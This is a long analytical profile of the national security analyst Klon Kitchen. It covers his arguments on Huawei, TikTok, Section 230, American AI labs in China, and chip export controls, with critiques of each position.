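# Klon Kitchen on technology, AI and national security: Heritage, AEI and Beacon Global Strategies

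## Intelligence work, the Senate and the Heritage Foundation, to early 2021

Klon Kitchen is an American national security analyst who writes about technology. He spent more than 15 years as an intelligence officer, advised a Republican senator, and then worked for two conservative think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and later the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). In February 2023, Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm that advises clients on policy, procurement and political risk, announced him as a managing director (Beacon Global Strategies, 2023). His views are of interest partly because he has argued about Chinese technology companies, and about how far Washington should regulate American ones, both as a think-tank scholar and as a consultant whose firm sells insight into how the government makes decisions.

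Kitchen had a degree in biblical studies and had recently applied to the FBI when the attacks of 11 September 2001 happened, and the Defense Department recruited him. On The Bill Walton Show (2019), an interview programme, he said he spent his early years there hunting terrorists, which took him to Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to George Mason University's *Klon Kitchen*, he was the lead analyst on al-Qaeda's senior leadership at the Defense Intelligence Agency and later worked on cyber strategy at the National Counterterrorism Center. He also worked on covert action and on counterproliferation, the effort to stop the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Kitchen told Walton that he had spent his whole career in joint posts, across agencies that had once worked separately, and that this had shaped how he thinks. His later work reflects this by treating trade, data and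 defence as one subject.

He moved from intelligence work to the Senate, where he was national security adviser to Ben Sasse of Nebraska and staff director of the Banking Committee's subcommittee on national security and international trade and finance. In Sasse's office he worked on the creation of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body of legislators, officials and outside experts that Congress set up to devise a national strategy for cyberspace. Kitchen contributed at the start and had left the Senate before Congress passed the founding act in August 2018. The earliest piece in the Heritage Foundation's *Klon Kitchen*, a commentary on Iranian hackers, dates from 28 March of that year. The commission reported in March 2020 with more than 80 recommendations. Its strategy, "layered cyber deterrence", was to shape how other states behave online, deny attackers any gain and keep the means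 to retaliate. Congress enacted a number of the recommendations, including the creation of a National Cyber Director in the White House.

Heritage hired him as senior research fellow for technology. On 11 May 2020 it launched a Center for Technology Policy with Kitchen as its first director (Heritage Foundation, 2020). The center's stated mission was to give policymakers and the public "the best insight and advice" on technology, and to promote conservative policies on global competition, security and the social, legal and economic effects of new technology. Heritage said in the announcement that it backs no policy that departs from its principles, such as free enterprise, limited government and a strong national defence. Corporations supplied 2% of Heritage's income in 2018 and individuals 67%, so Heritage depended little in these years on the companies Kitchen wrote about.

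### Google and artificial intelligence

Kitchen's early writing on AI at Heritage grew out of disagreements with Google's employees. In June 2018, after employees protested, Google told its staff that it would not renew a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage. Later that month, in *Google Searching for Moral High Ground in the Wrong Places* (2018), Kitchen called the company's employees gifted but "profoundly ignorant", and said their ignorance threatened national security. He argued that the government cannot protect the country without direct support from the private sector, and that Google's employees may have deluded themselves into thinking their fate was separate from America's.

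Kitchen's next quarrel was over Google's treatment of Kay Coles James, Heritage's president, whom the company had named to an eight-member outside council on AI ethics. Employees petitioned for her removal over views they called "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported, and Google soon disbanded the council. In the Washington Examiner's *If Google had listened to a conservative*, Kitchen noted that he worked for James and complained that the petition "grossly misrepresented" her and that Google had given in to a mob. By May 2020 he was also warning about China, in a Heritage video titled "We Should Be Worried About China's Plans for Artificial Intelligence".

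### Huawei and 5G

Kitchen made his name at Heritage with his work on China. In April 2019 he published *The U.S. Must Treat China as a National Security Threat to 5G*, a short report on the fifth generation of mobile networks, which American carriers were then starting to build. By his figures, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei held about 30% of the global mobile market and might win half of the 5G market.

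Kitchen argued for treating Huawei as an arm of the Chinese state. Chinese law requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts" and lets the intelligence agencies force their way into any server inside the country. He also pointed to civil-military fusion, China's policy of having companies and the state share technology for military and political ends. He called Huawei the prototype because Beijing subsidised it heavily and security officials in several countries accused it of espionage. He concluded that it hardly matters whether the company wants to spy, and that the "only safe assumption" is that Beijing will exploit whatever data Chinese companies collect and hold on Chinese servers. American military and intelligence traffic runs over commercial networks, so Huawei's presence in those networks would put that traffic at risk.

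Kitchen wanted the government to tell industry in unclassified detail what it knew about the threat, and to publish the laws and business practices that would disqualify a supplier. He also wanted it to keep out foreign technology that creates backdoors or other weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and to press its closest intelligence allies to do the same. He argued that the federal committee that reviews foreign investment should stop companies with a record of insecure products from investing in American start-ups. Last, he expected China to build much of the world's 5G whatever the United States did, so he said the armed forces and intelligence agencies had to learn to work over "zero-trust" networks, meaning networks that an adversary might own.

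He firmly opposed state ownership. A leaked White House staff draft had suggested a single government-built 5G network, and the Harvard professor Susan Crawford had called for a nationalised one, arguing that China was far ahead in fibre-optic cable. Kitchen accepted the gap (nearly 80% of Chinese broadband users had fibre, against roughly 25% of Americans) but denied that it meant China led in innovation overall. He warned that a federal network would become like Amtrak and the Postal Service.

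Kitchen's argument is weakest where it moves from Chinese law to Huawei's equipment. A law requiring companies to hand over data on Chinese servers does not by itself give the Chinese state access to data inside an American carrier's network. Huawei's equipment would have to leak that data, and Kitchen offered little evidence that it had. He repeated the argument to the Senate that November in *Cybersecurity Threats to Corporate and Personal Data* (2019), where his footnote for the accusations of espionage pointed to an American indictment for theft of trade secrets. As evidence of Britain's "grave doubts", he cited the board that oversees Britain's testing of Huawei products, which had found serious engineering faults. British cyber-security officials did not attribute those faults to interference by the Chinese state.

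Schneier on Security (2020), the blog of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, accepted that Beijing could force Huawei to build in backdoors but argued that attempts at eavesdropping "would almost certainly be detectable". It described a more insidious risk, that China might degrade or cut off communications during a conflict. This weakens Kitchen's emphasis on stolen data but not his conclusion. It arguably gives that conclusion better support, since a state can hold a power to disrupt in reserve for years without leaving any evidence. The Wilson Center (2021), a research institute in Washington, objected more broadly, calling for a 5G risk policy "not predominantly focused on China and untrusted vendors". Kitchen had already conceded part of this, telling The Bill Walton Show that a switch to Nokia or Ericsson would remove much of the threat but not all of it, because their supply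 chains also ran through China.

Washington did move against Huawei, partly through export controls, legal limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad. In mid-May 2019, a month after Kitchen's report came out, the Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to it. Kitchen said on the same programme that this happened "only a couple of days" after his report, and he mistakenly placed the list at the Treasury. The sequence is no evidence that the report prompted the decision. Heritage made a more modest claim in 2020, saying he had "helped shape public opinion on Huawei".

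### TikTok and Chinese data law

In November 2019 Kitchen extended the same reasoning from network equipment to apps. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on the technology industry's ties to China, and Kitchen testified about a Chinese law due to take effect in January 2020. He said the law would require every company in China, including foreign ones, to arrange its networks so that the state could access all the data on them, including confidential data and trade secrets, with no exemptions. It would also, he said, outlaw virtual private networks, the encrypted links that foreign firms used to keep their business private, if they shut the government out.

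His written testimony does not mention TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that had drawn attention to the hearing. He connected his testimony to the app in person, and explained the connection to Walton two days later. TikTok collects a great deal of data. He said the data go "automatically" to Chinese servers because of Chinese law, and that the government has access to them because the company is also Chinese. He thought the same would be true of essentially any Chinese company.

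TikTok told Good Morning America that it stored American users' data in the United States, with a backup in Singapore, and that none of it was subject to Chinese law. If its account of its servers was accurate, Kitchen was wrong that the data flowed automatically to China. But this did not answer his point about ownership, because a Chinese parent company is legally required to assist the intelligence services even if the data is stored in the United States. TikTok's general manager also wrote to Hawley that the content moderators took no direction from Beijing, although former employees had told the Washington Post that content decisions had often come from China as recently as that spring, according to The Jakarta Post's *Apple, TikTok faulted by US Republican senator over China ties* (2019). Kitchen later called for a ban on TikTok.

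His forecast about the January law looks exaggerated. He cited no text for it, and he told Walton that he had at first doubted his own reading. He was reassured because other experts agreed and a Microsoft witness at the hearing had not contradicted him, but that is weak evidence of what a statute requires. The date fits China's Cryptography Law, which took effect on 1 January 2020 and permits companies to use commercial encryption to protect their networks. Even so, within two weeks of the hearing Hawley introduced a bill to restrict the flow of Americans' sensitive data to China (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Introduces Bill to Address National Security Concerns*, 2019).

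### Section 230

Kitchen's last major report for Heritage dealt with American companies. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website is not the publisher or speaker of what its users post, which blocks most lawsuits over material that the site leaves up. The section also protects a site that removes material "in good faith" because it finds the material obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Congress was reacting to a court ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy had filtered profanity from its message boards, and the court held that this made it a publisher, liable for a user's defamatory post that it had missed.

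By 2020 many conservatives believed that Facebook, Twitter and Google were using this protection to suppress them, and President Trump wanted the law repealed. Kitchen published *Section 230—Mend It, Don't End It* (2020) on 27 October, the day before a Senate hearing with technology executives, as Bluey (2020) reported in the Daily Signal, then Heritage's news outlet. He thought the law's purpose was sound but blamed vague wording and generous court rulings for extending its reach.

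He wanted to fix the law largely by clarifying its definitions. He recommended a Justice Department draft under which "good faith" would require a company to publish its rules, apply them consistently, avoid pretexts and tell users why it had removed their posts. He would delete "otherwise objectionable" or protect removals only when the company had an objectively reasonable belief that the material fell into one of the named categories. He also wanted Congress to decide when putting a warning label on someone else's post makes a platform a publisher. A "Bad Samaritan" exception would remove protection from services that purposely promote or facilitate federal crimes, and the law would state that it does not weaken statutes on terrorism, child sex abuse and cyberstalking. Section 230 would lapse every seven years unless Congress re-enacted it. Kitchen opposed making the protection depend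 on giving police access to encrypted data, as several bills then in circulation would have done, because he thought such access would damage cyber-security.

Matthew Feeney of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had already argued in *Defending the Indispensable* (2020) that allegations of anti-conservative bias do not justify reform. Kitchen's evidence of bias was slight. He cited a few incidents, and polls in which three-quarters of adults said that social media companies censor political views, but such polls measure public suspicion, not actual censorship. He granted that conservatives were "largely thriving online", but argued that he did not need to prove bias, because immunity is a privilege that newspapers do not get in print, and companies that have lost the public's trust cannot expect Congress to extend it on the old terms.

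That answer is a better argument for reviewing the law than for his particular changes. Some of his worst examples, such as a site devoted to posting nude images without consent, involve material that a site kept online. The clause about removals gives such a site little help, so deleting "otherwise objectionable" would barely affect it. The Bad Samaritan exception might affect it, but only where the conduct breaks federal criminal law. The good-faith test also has a practical problem. It would forbid a platform to remove one post while intentionally leaving up a similar one, and Kitchen himself noted that users upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Almost anyone whose video was removed could find a comparable one still online and sue over whether the difference was intentional.

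Kitchen anticipated some of this. He warned conservatives that fear of lawsuits could lead platforms either to stop moderating, which would mean more pornography, or to remove far more content, which would likely hurt conservative speech. He also pointed out that the changes would apply to every website, including Heritage's. He rejected calls to regulate social media companies as public utilities, and told Walton in late 2020 that antitrust was a separate question.

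Kitchen was milder still in a March 2021 podcast, ITIF's *The Political Debate Over Section 230, With Klon Kitchen*. He said platforms "absolutely" should set their own standards for speech, and that people who complain of censorship by private companies are making a category mistake. Often, he said, the company has applied its rules consistently and the user dislikes the rules. He held the seven-year expiry "the most loosely" of his proposals. It is also the most open to an objection to later plans to let the law lapse, quoted in Reason's *Ending Section 230 Would Kill the Internet as We Know It*: large companies can afford to fight meritless suits without Section 230, but small sites and community forums cannot. Heritage has since published a harder line than his. Its *A Measure That Would Force Big Tech To Protect Kids Online*, by a former Heritage researcher, backs a December 2025 Senate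 bill that would end Section 230 outright on 1 January 2027.

Kitchen had moved to AEI by the time of the podcast. The Heritage Foundation's announcement of his successor, *Lora Ries to Lead Heritage's Center for Technology Policy* (2021), is dated 4 February and describes him as "departing" after more than three years. He had run the centre for about nine months.

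## The AEI fellowship and the newsletters, 2021 to 2022

Kitchen probably joined AEI in February 2021, the month Heritage named his successor. In *Kitchen Sync Realism*, an undated episode of the podcast The Remnant, host Jonah Goldberg introduced him as a "newly minted AEI fellow". According to George Mason University, Kitchen studied how new technologies change statecraft, intelligence and warfare, concentrating on cybersecurity, AI, robotics and quantum science. His remit was narrower than at Heritage and centred on defence. The Hewlett Foundation gave AEI a two-year grant for a new programme on much the same subjects, according to the foundation's *American Enterprise Institute*.

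### The Kitchen Sync and The Current

Kitchen made much of his case in these years in a newsletter, The Kitchen Sync, which he had sent out informally for several years before moving it to Substack on 8 February 2021. In *The Kitchen Sync is on Substack!* (2021), he promised a free briefing every Monday, in text and audio. Paying "insiders" would eventually also get a Friday discussion thread, longer "deep dives" and breaking news. He didn't say how many subscribers he had, but described them as curious laypeople, senior policymakers, military and intelligence leaders, and executives at some of the world's most influential companies.

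Each briefing explained what had happened and why it mattered, listed the key points, and then gave Kitchen's opinion under the heading "What I'm Thinking". One of the three items in the *Monday Brief for 08 March 2021* covered the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in the 2019 defence authorisation act. The newly published 754-page report began with a warning that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, and an academy and civilian reserve to train technologists for government. A single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and the commissioners asked for perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing and $40 billion for AI research.

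Kitchen liked the report because it was "a realist document". As an example, he cited the commission's refusal to support a global ban on autonomous weapons. Its two chairs defended the refusal by arguing that China and Russia would not comply with a ban. Kitchen expected some readers to dismiss the proposed spending as a wish list and a recipe for government overreach. He agreed that those risks were real but thought the threats were too, and concluded that Americans would have to accept "deep, but voluntary, collaborations" between government and industry.

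This was a more favourable view of federal spending than Kitchen had taken in 2019, when he compared a government 5G network to Amtrak. The two positions are compatible, since he had objected to state ownership and the commission proposed to subsidise private chip factories. He was still reading the report and did not examine whether $35 billion was enough, or how much of it would pay for factories that companies meant to build anyway. Congress later provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022.

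The rest of the issue was less partisan than readers might have expected from his Heritage job. Kitchen praised the Biden administration for acting "thoughtfully, coherently, and aggressively" towards China, and noted that its aims largely matched President Trump's. He also rejected FBI Director Christopher Wray's request for special access to encrypted messages. He had opposed such access in his Section 230 report, and now added that companies that protect their customers' data are doing national security work, so the government should treat them as allies.

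He returned to chips in the *Friday Brief for 10 December 2021*, where he considered what the United States should do before a possible war over Taiwan. He wanted American specialists to start searching Taiwanese networks for Chinese intruders, because it would be too late once a war began. He also wanted Washington and Taipei to identify the key engineers at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced chips, and plan for their safety. He argued that new factories in America would not be enough without the people who knew how to run them. He wanted builders of new chip plants to take the precautions used for military bases and nuclear weapons depots, on the assumption that Beijing would try to compromise the sites.

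The point about the engineers is the most useful of these because he identifies something that subsidies for buildings cannot buy. His standard for the supply chain is much harder to meet. He wrote that chip production takes thousands of steps and that every one had to be free of Chinese influence. He did not rank the steps, so a government following his advice would not know which to secure first.

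In early 2022 he took the newsletter to The Dispatch, a conservative digital media company that Goldberg had co-founded. In The Dispatch's *An Important Update*, he said the move was "all about impact" and would bring him tens of thousands of readers. He announced the first issue for Thursday 3 March. On the eve of the launch, he told subscribers in *In Appreciation* that The Kitchen Sync was shutting down and that its successor, The Current, would go only to paying readers after the first couple of weeks. The paywall fitted awkwardly with his stated goal of raising public awareness.

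The Current lasted less than a year. Kitchen ended it in early 2023, days before Beacon announced his appointment. He explained in The Dispatch's *Farewell (But Not Goodbye)* that he would be representing technology companies and could never "credibly claim independence". The Dispatch's archive of *The Current* is marked "no longer sending" and includes the older Substack issues. Kitchen later revived the newsletter's original name, The Kitchen Sync. The National Security Institute at George Mason lists an article on AI's energy demand that he published there on 1 April 2024, and Reletter's directory entry, *The Kitchen Sync*, shows a post from about that year announcing the newsletter on LinkedIn.

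### American AI laboratories in China

In August 2021 Kitchen and Bill Drexel, then a research assistant at AEI, published *Pull US AI Research Out of China* in Defense One, a news site on military affairs. The United States and its allies had recently blamed China for hacking Microsoft's Exchange email software. Kitchen and Drexel complained that Washington was ignoring the AI laboratories that American companies ran in China, which they said helped Chinese hackers.

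Kitchen and Drexel cited an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that 10% of the AI laboratories of Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were in China at the end of 2020. Their main example was Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, the company's largest laboratory outside the United States. They quoted an assessment that called it the "single most important institution" in the growth of Chinese AI. Google had also opened an AI centre in China. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Congress in May 2021 that the centre was closed, but Kitchen and Drexel pointed out that it had run for nearly three years.

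They assumed that the Communist Party could see whatever the laboratories produced, because Chinese law obliges technology companies to hand over data and any security flaws they find, and the state also acquires foreign technology by underhand means. The state might use the research to build its own hacking tools instead of relying on foreign ones, and to strengthen surveillance and censorship. On the latter, they cited work that Microsoft's laboratory had co-authored in 2018 with the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. They argued that the research would also reach the armed forces, because so much AI has both civilian and military uses. They quoted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had said in 2019 that Google's centre was "indirectly benefitting the Chinese military", a claim Google disputed.

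The 2018 collaboration is their best evidence because it involved a named laboratory and a military partner, and the research had clear uses in repression. The link to hacking, which they opened with, is much weaker, since they identified no attack that drew on work from an American laboratory. Some of their other examples, such as Cisco's help with China's internet firewall and Intel chips in Xinjiang, concern equipment sales and would be just as troubling if no American company did research in China.

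They were also vague about the remedy. They suggested a law requiring companies to give detailed assurances that China could not exploit their staff, data or research for hacking or human rights abuses. Another rule would bar companies that contract with the Chinese government from working for the US government. They called the laboratories the urgent problem, yet proposed no specific rule for closing them. The demand for assurances might have forced the laboratories to close anyway, because no company could honestly give such assurances if the party had an "open door" to every laboratory, as they believed. A compulsory withdrawal would also be hard to reconcile with the voluntary cooperation that Kitchen had recommended in March.

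The best counter-argument is that America also gained from this research. MacroPolo (2019), a research project on China's economy, described how a small team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory developed ResNet, a technique that greatly improved neural networks' performance by letting engineers stack many more layers. The team won two leading image-recognition contests in 2015, and by 2017 ResNet was a core part of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind. Closing the laboratory would have put such discoveries at risk without stopping Chinese engineers from reading papers published elsewhere.

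ResNet also improves facial recognition, so the example partly supports Kitchen and Drexel's fears. But because the technique was public, the Chinese police could have used it wherever Microsoft had invented it. The stronger argument against the laboratory is that the people it trained left with skills and contacts that no paper contains. Drexel emphasized this more in a July 2023 interview with the Federal Newswire, saying that the list of the Beijing laboratory's alumni "reads as a who's who". But the company benefits too, since a company that leaves Beijing loses its easiest way of hiring Chinese researchers.

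On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls that stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the controls "a genuine landmark". Kitchen and Drexel had worried about knowledge, because they had written that American companies held most of the valuable insights in advanced AI. The administration judged differently what China lacks and restricted computing power, which is easier to count and to stop at a border.

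A proposal much closer to theirs came in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that could compete with American ones. Senator Hawley's office described the bill in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. It would forbid American companies to conduct AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and would ban trade in AI technology with China and investment in Chinese AI. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the bill would harm the American innovation Hawley meant it to protect.

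DeepSeek also drew attention to the practice of training a model on the outputs of an American one. Chinese companies can acquire American technology this way without a laboratory in Beijing, so withdrawing American researchers from China would not prevent it. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's model, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. In April 2026, the administration promised action against the practice.

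### "Ban TikTok Now"

Kitchen was blunter about TikTok. He titled one article "Ban TikTok Now" and signed off the last issue of The Current with "P.S.: Ban TikTok!" He had also urged listeners of The Remnant to delete the app. By December 2022 another Dispatch newsletter, *The Clock is Ticking for TikTok*, was addressing him as 'Klon "Delete TikTok" Kitchen'.

Kitchen still based his case against TikTok on his 2019 argument that its Chinese parent, ByteDance, must assist the Chinese state. AEI interviewed him on its podcast and repeated the episode in April 2023 as *WTH is Tik Tok So Dangerous?* In its introduction, AEI wrote that the app was gathering users' locations, keystrokes, activity in other apps, and even encrypted data that might become useful one day. Because more than a third of Americans used the app, AEI presented it as a danger to the whole country, not only to people with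 government secrets.

Part of this case had grown stronger since 2019, when TikTok answered such concerns by saying that it stored American data outside China. *The road to a possible TikTok-Congress deal* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2022) recounts that in June 2022 BuzzFeed News obtained recordings of more than 80 internal meetings. They showed that employees in China had repeatedly opened private data about American users between September 2021 and January 2022, so storing the data elsewhere had offered little protection. The recordings did not show that the employees had passed anything to the Chinese government, and AEI went beyond the evidence when it wrote that the app "directly feeds" data to it.

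As a compromise, TikTok proposed a separate American subsidiary in which the software company Oracle would supervise the data, the recommendation system and the moderation of posts. TikTok estimated the cost at $1.5 billion, plus at least $700 million a year. The Columbia Journalism Review cited Kitchen among researchers who doubted that such oversight would achieve anything. His doubt follows from his premise, because ByteDance would still have owned the subsidiary.

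The main objection to a TikTok ban came from defenders of free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the government must first show specific evidence of a real problem and then offer a narrowly tailored solution. It preferred a privacy law covering every company, which would reduce the personal data that any government could exploit. Evelyn Douek (2024) argued in *The Government's Disturbing Rationale for Banning TikTok* that vague security fears could not justify closing an app on which about 170 million Americans talk, joke and argue about politics. David Cole, a former legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union, said on WNYC Studios' *Farewell TikTok* that the government had offered "no evidence" that TikTok had ever given China user data or served Americans propaganda on China's behalf.

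Kitchen's reasoning does not depend on proof of past abuse. If Chinese law gives Beijing power over ByteDance, waiting for an incident means acting after Beijing has the data. But this is a stronger argument for ending Chinese ownership than for closing the app, and Americans could keep using TikTok after a forced sale. It also does not answer the point about privacy law, because a ban would leave open loopholes that are not specific to TikTok. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, judged that the threat of Chinese legal control was "real and ongoing" but that the other risks involved such loopholes, including the sheer amount of data about Americans.

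Congress barred TikTok from federal devices in December 2022, and CSIS noted in *Banning TikTok Will Not Solve U.S. Online Disinformation Problems* that a growing number of states did the same with their own. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the app or see it banned. A federal appeals court upheld the law unanimously that December, and the Supreme Court upheld it two days before the deadline. Both courts rejected the constitutional objection, but they did not rule on whether the law was wise.

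TikTok then went dark in the United States for about 12 hours, Trivium China reported. The Quincy Institute, in *The Lessons of Tik Tok*, took the public opposition as a warning that measures against China can hurt Americans without improving the US strategic position. President Trump repeatedly put off enforcement through 2025. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors, in which ByteDance kept 19.9%. Oracle, which TikTok had earlier proposed as a supervisor, became a part owner and took charge of securing the data. The sale was not the ban Kitchen had wanted, but it removed most of the Chinese ownership that was the basis of his case.

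## The move to Beacon and the 2023 testimony on military AI

On 2 February 2023, Beacon Global Strategies announced Kitchen's appointment as head of its Global Technology Policy Practice. He kept a post at AEI as a nonresident senior fellow, a scholar who publishes under a think tank's name while working mainly elsewhere.

Former officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA founded Beacon in 2013. The firm had ties to both parties. The Intercept (2015) reported that two of its founders were close to Hillary Clinton and that members of its advisory board briefed Republican presidential candidates. It soon had more than a dozen clients, mostly defence contractors. Beacon said it did not lobby, and it had not registered as a lobbying firm. It did not answer The Intercept's questions about its clients or its work for them.

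According to Beacon Global Strategies' *Practice Areas*, Kitchen's practice helps technology companies anticipate government policy and stay competitive. Other practices help defence and aerospace companies win sales at home and abroad, and steer commercial technology companies towards government contracts. In January 2026 the firm added an export controls practice led by Meghan Harris, a former White House and Commerce Department official, according to Beacon Global Strategies (2026). The new practice serves clients in industries such as semiconductors and critical minerals.

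Little is public about who pays for this work. Siviq's *Beacon Global Strategies LLC*, a page compiled from nonprofit tax returns, lists $640,000 from American Edge for the 2022 tax year. Facebook had helped fund American Edge, and a watchdog quoted by Nordot alleged that the group existed to attack bills that would regulate technology companies. The entry describes the work only as a "global strategic" service and does not show whether Kitchen took part.

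Kitchen appears to still hold both jobs. Beacon's staff page lists them together, and the page seems recent because it also announces the hiring of Michael Sobolik, who was still at the Hudson Institute in May 2026. Kitchen also kept writing for AEI about subjects his firm works on. A list from George Mason University's National Security Institute includes his mid-2024 AEI articles on American supremacy in AI and cloud computing, and on what business leaders should know about Chinese cyber threats.

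### The hearing and his affiliations

Kitchen testified on 18 July 2023 before a House Armed Services subcommittee that was studying AI on the battlefield. The other witnesses were Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems and has the Pentagon as a customer, and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot.

The cover of Kitchen's written statement, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (2023), gives only his AEI post. The official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), lists him as a nonresident senior fellow at AEI. The chairman, Mike Gallagher, introduced him as an AEI scholar whom many on Capitol Hill ask for advice, and nobody at the hearing mentioned Beacon. Neither document mentions that Kitchen advised technology companies for a living.

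That does not show he kept the job from the committee. Beacon had announced it five months earlier, and House witnesses file a separate disclosure form. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, has criticised those forms for a "personal capacity" loophole, though it found witnesses before the Armed Services Committee more open about funding than other witnesses.

### Algorithms, data and hardware

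Kitchen told the subcommittee that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, might be moving the contest with China back in America's favour. He divided the contest into algorithms, data and hardware. A year earlier, he said, he would have given America the lead in algorithms and China the lead in data. He would have called hardware a "jump ball", because American companies design the most advanced chips but factories "deep within China's sphere of influence" make most of them.

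He was now more optimistic about America's chances in all three. Americans dominated the science behind large language models, and the world's best researchers still wanted to work in the United States. On hardware, both parties supported limits on China's access to advanced chips. His view of data had changed most. The Communist Party could still see whatever data Chinese people and companies produced, but the new models drew on the open internet, so this privileged access might matter less. He also hoped that censorship and repression would bias China's data and ultimately limit its AI. In his spoken remarks, he also mentioned the promise of synthetic data, which AI systems generate to train other systems.

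Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, asked which data military AI needs. Kitchen conceded that his argument about synthetic data was "in one sense aspirational" and agreed with Wang that the armed forces' own data would matter most on the battlefield. Wang said American forces generated 22 terabytes of data a day and wasted most of it, because people overwrote the hard drives or left them in closets.

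Kitchen called access to foreign researchers essential for national security, but when a member asked whether Congress should lower immigration barriers, he said the subject was outside his expertise. He defended Chinese students against the suspicion that they take American technology home, citing Georgetown University research that the vast majority stay in the West. He was far more worried about TikTok and China's purchases of Americans' data. He had also favoured having researchers in America in 2021, when he wanted American AI research out of China.

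America has kept its lead, though China has stayed close behind. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts China's top models "several months or more" behind the American frontier, with American models clearly ahead across a wide range of benchmarks. That supports Kitchen's judgement that the United States could hold the advantage, but the margin is thin for someone who hoped to build a lasting lead. Wang had also given the hearing a reason for caution when he said that Americans invented the original facial recognition techniques and that China then raced ahead with government money.

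Kitchen's hope about censorship has fared worse. Wang had gone further at the hearing and predicted that Beijing would "squash" much of the technology because it could not censor it. But Chinese laboratories came within months of the frontier under Beijing's content rules. Brookings attributes their difficulties to a shortage of computing power and capital. Censorship may still weaken Chinese models in ways these comparisons don't show, since benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and coding barely cover the subjects that the party censors. However, mathematics, reasoning and coding are the skills that matter for most military and commercial uses.

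Synthetic data can help China as well as America. A Chinese company can train its model on the outputs of an American one, as David Sacks accused DeepSeek of doing.

Kitchen nearly anticipated this problem. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether AI would spread as nuclear weapons had. Kitchen replied that private companies were developing AI for commercial use, much of it as open source, resulting in "instant proliferation" of the underlying technology. He expected countries to apply it differently. If he was right, a lead in algorithms is worth less than his opening statement implied, because rivals can copy much of it within months.

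### The dispute over chip controls

Hardware is harder to copy, and Kitchen wanted the US government to go further in controlling it. He called limits on Chinese cloud services "an excellent next step" but did not explain what he meant. He could have meant keeping Chinese cloud companies out of foreign markets, or stopping Chinese customers from renting American computing power. The second would close a gap in the chip controls, because a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips that never enter China. The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, reports that export controls have since expanded to cover this kind of remote computing, and that in 2026 the Trump administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. These restrictions suggest that the government does not accept that proliferation of the most capable systems is inevitable.

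At the hearing, Gallagher pointed out that China could still buy slightly less advanced chips. Kitchen answered that government and industry were still adjusting the rules, and said he had "high confidence" that they would find the right way forward. Wang was more concerned, noting reports that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had already bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that year.

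The consensus Kitchen described has since weakened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would license sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, said, "This decision is nuts." A separate Brookings article defended the decision, provided that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is not imminent. It argued that policymakers must weigh the advantage that controls protect against the damage they do to other American interests, such as global market share, and that badly designed controls have often backfired.

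Supporters of controls disagree about what needs fixing. Before he joined Beacon, Sobolik argued in *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute* for restricting sales of advanced chips because China had already used American ones for military training. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate that controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and military advantages.

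In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for AEI, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) looked instead at the machines that print circuits onto silicon. They found that the rules relied on what buyers said they would make, when the better test was what a machine could produce. They proposed a presumption against selling any such machine to China, and limits on servicing by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines Chinese factories already use. These measures would target the manufacture of logic chips, which do the calculating and which they consider China's most consequential bottleneck.

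Other critics doubt that export controls can do as much as their supporters want. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, called the current system "the worst of both worlds", because key technology leaks to China while American companies lose some of their incentive to invest. They noted that American chips had helped Chinese developers catch up.

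Much of this evidence is compatible. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power partly because of the controls, as Brookings found, and the leaks help explain why the shortage has not stopped them. Kitchen claimed only that the controls "meaningfully constrain" China, and that still looks right. He was too confident about the politics, since Washington was still arguing three years after the hearing over whether to sell China advanced chips.

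### How AI would pay for defence

Kitchen also said that the United States was spending too little on its armed forces and that its arms industry was struggling to keep up with the demands of the war in Ukraine. He cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy, or about twice as much if companies also built it into their existing software. He hoped that such growth would get America's "economic house in order" and fund its national security for a generation or more.

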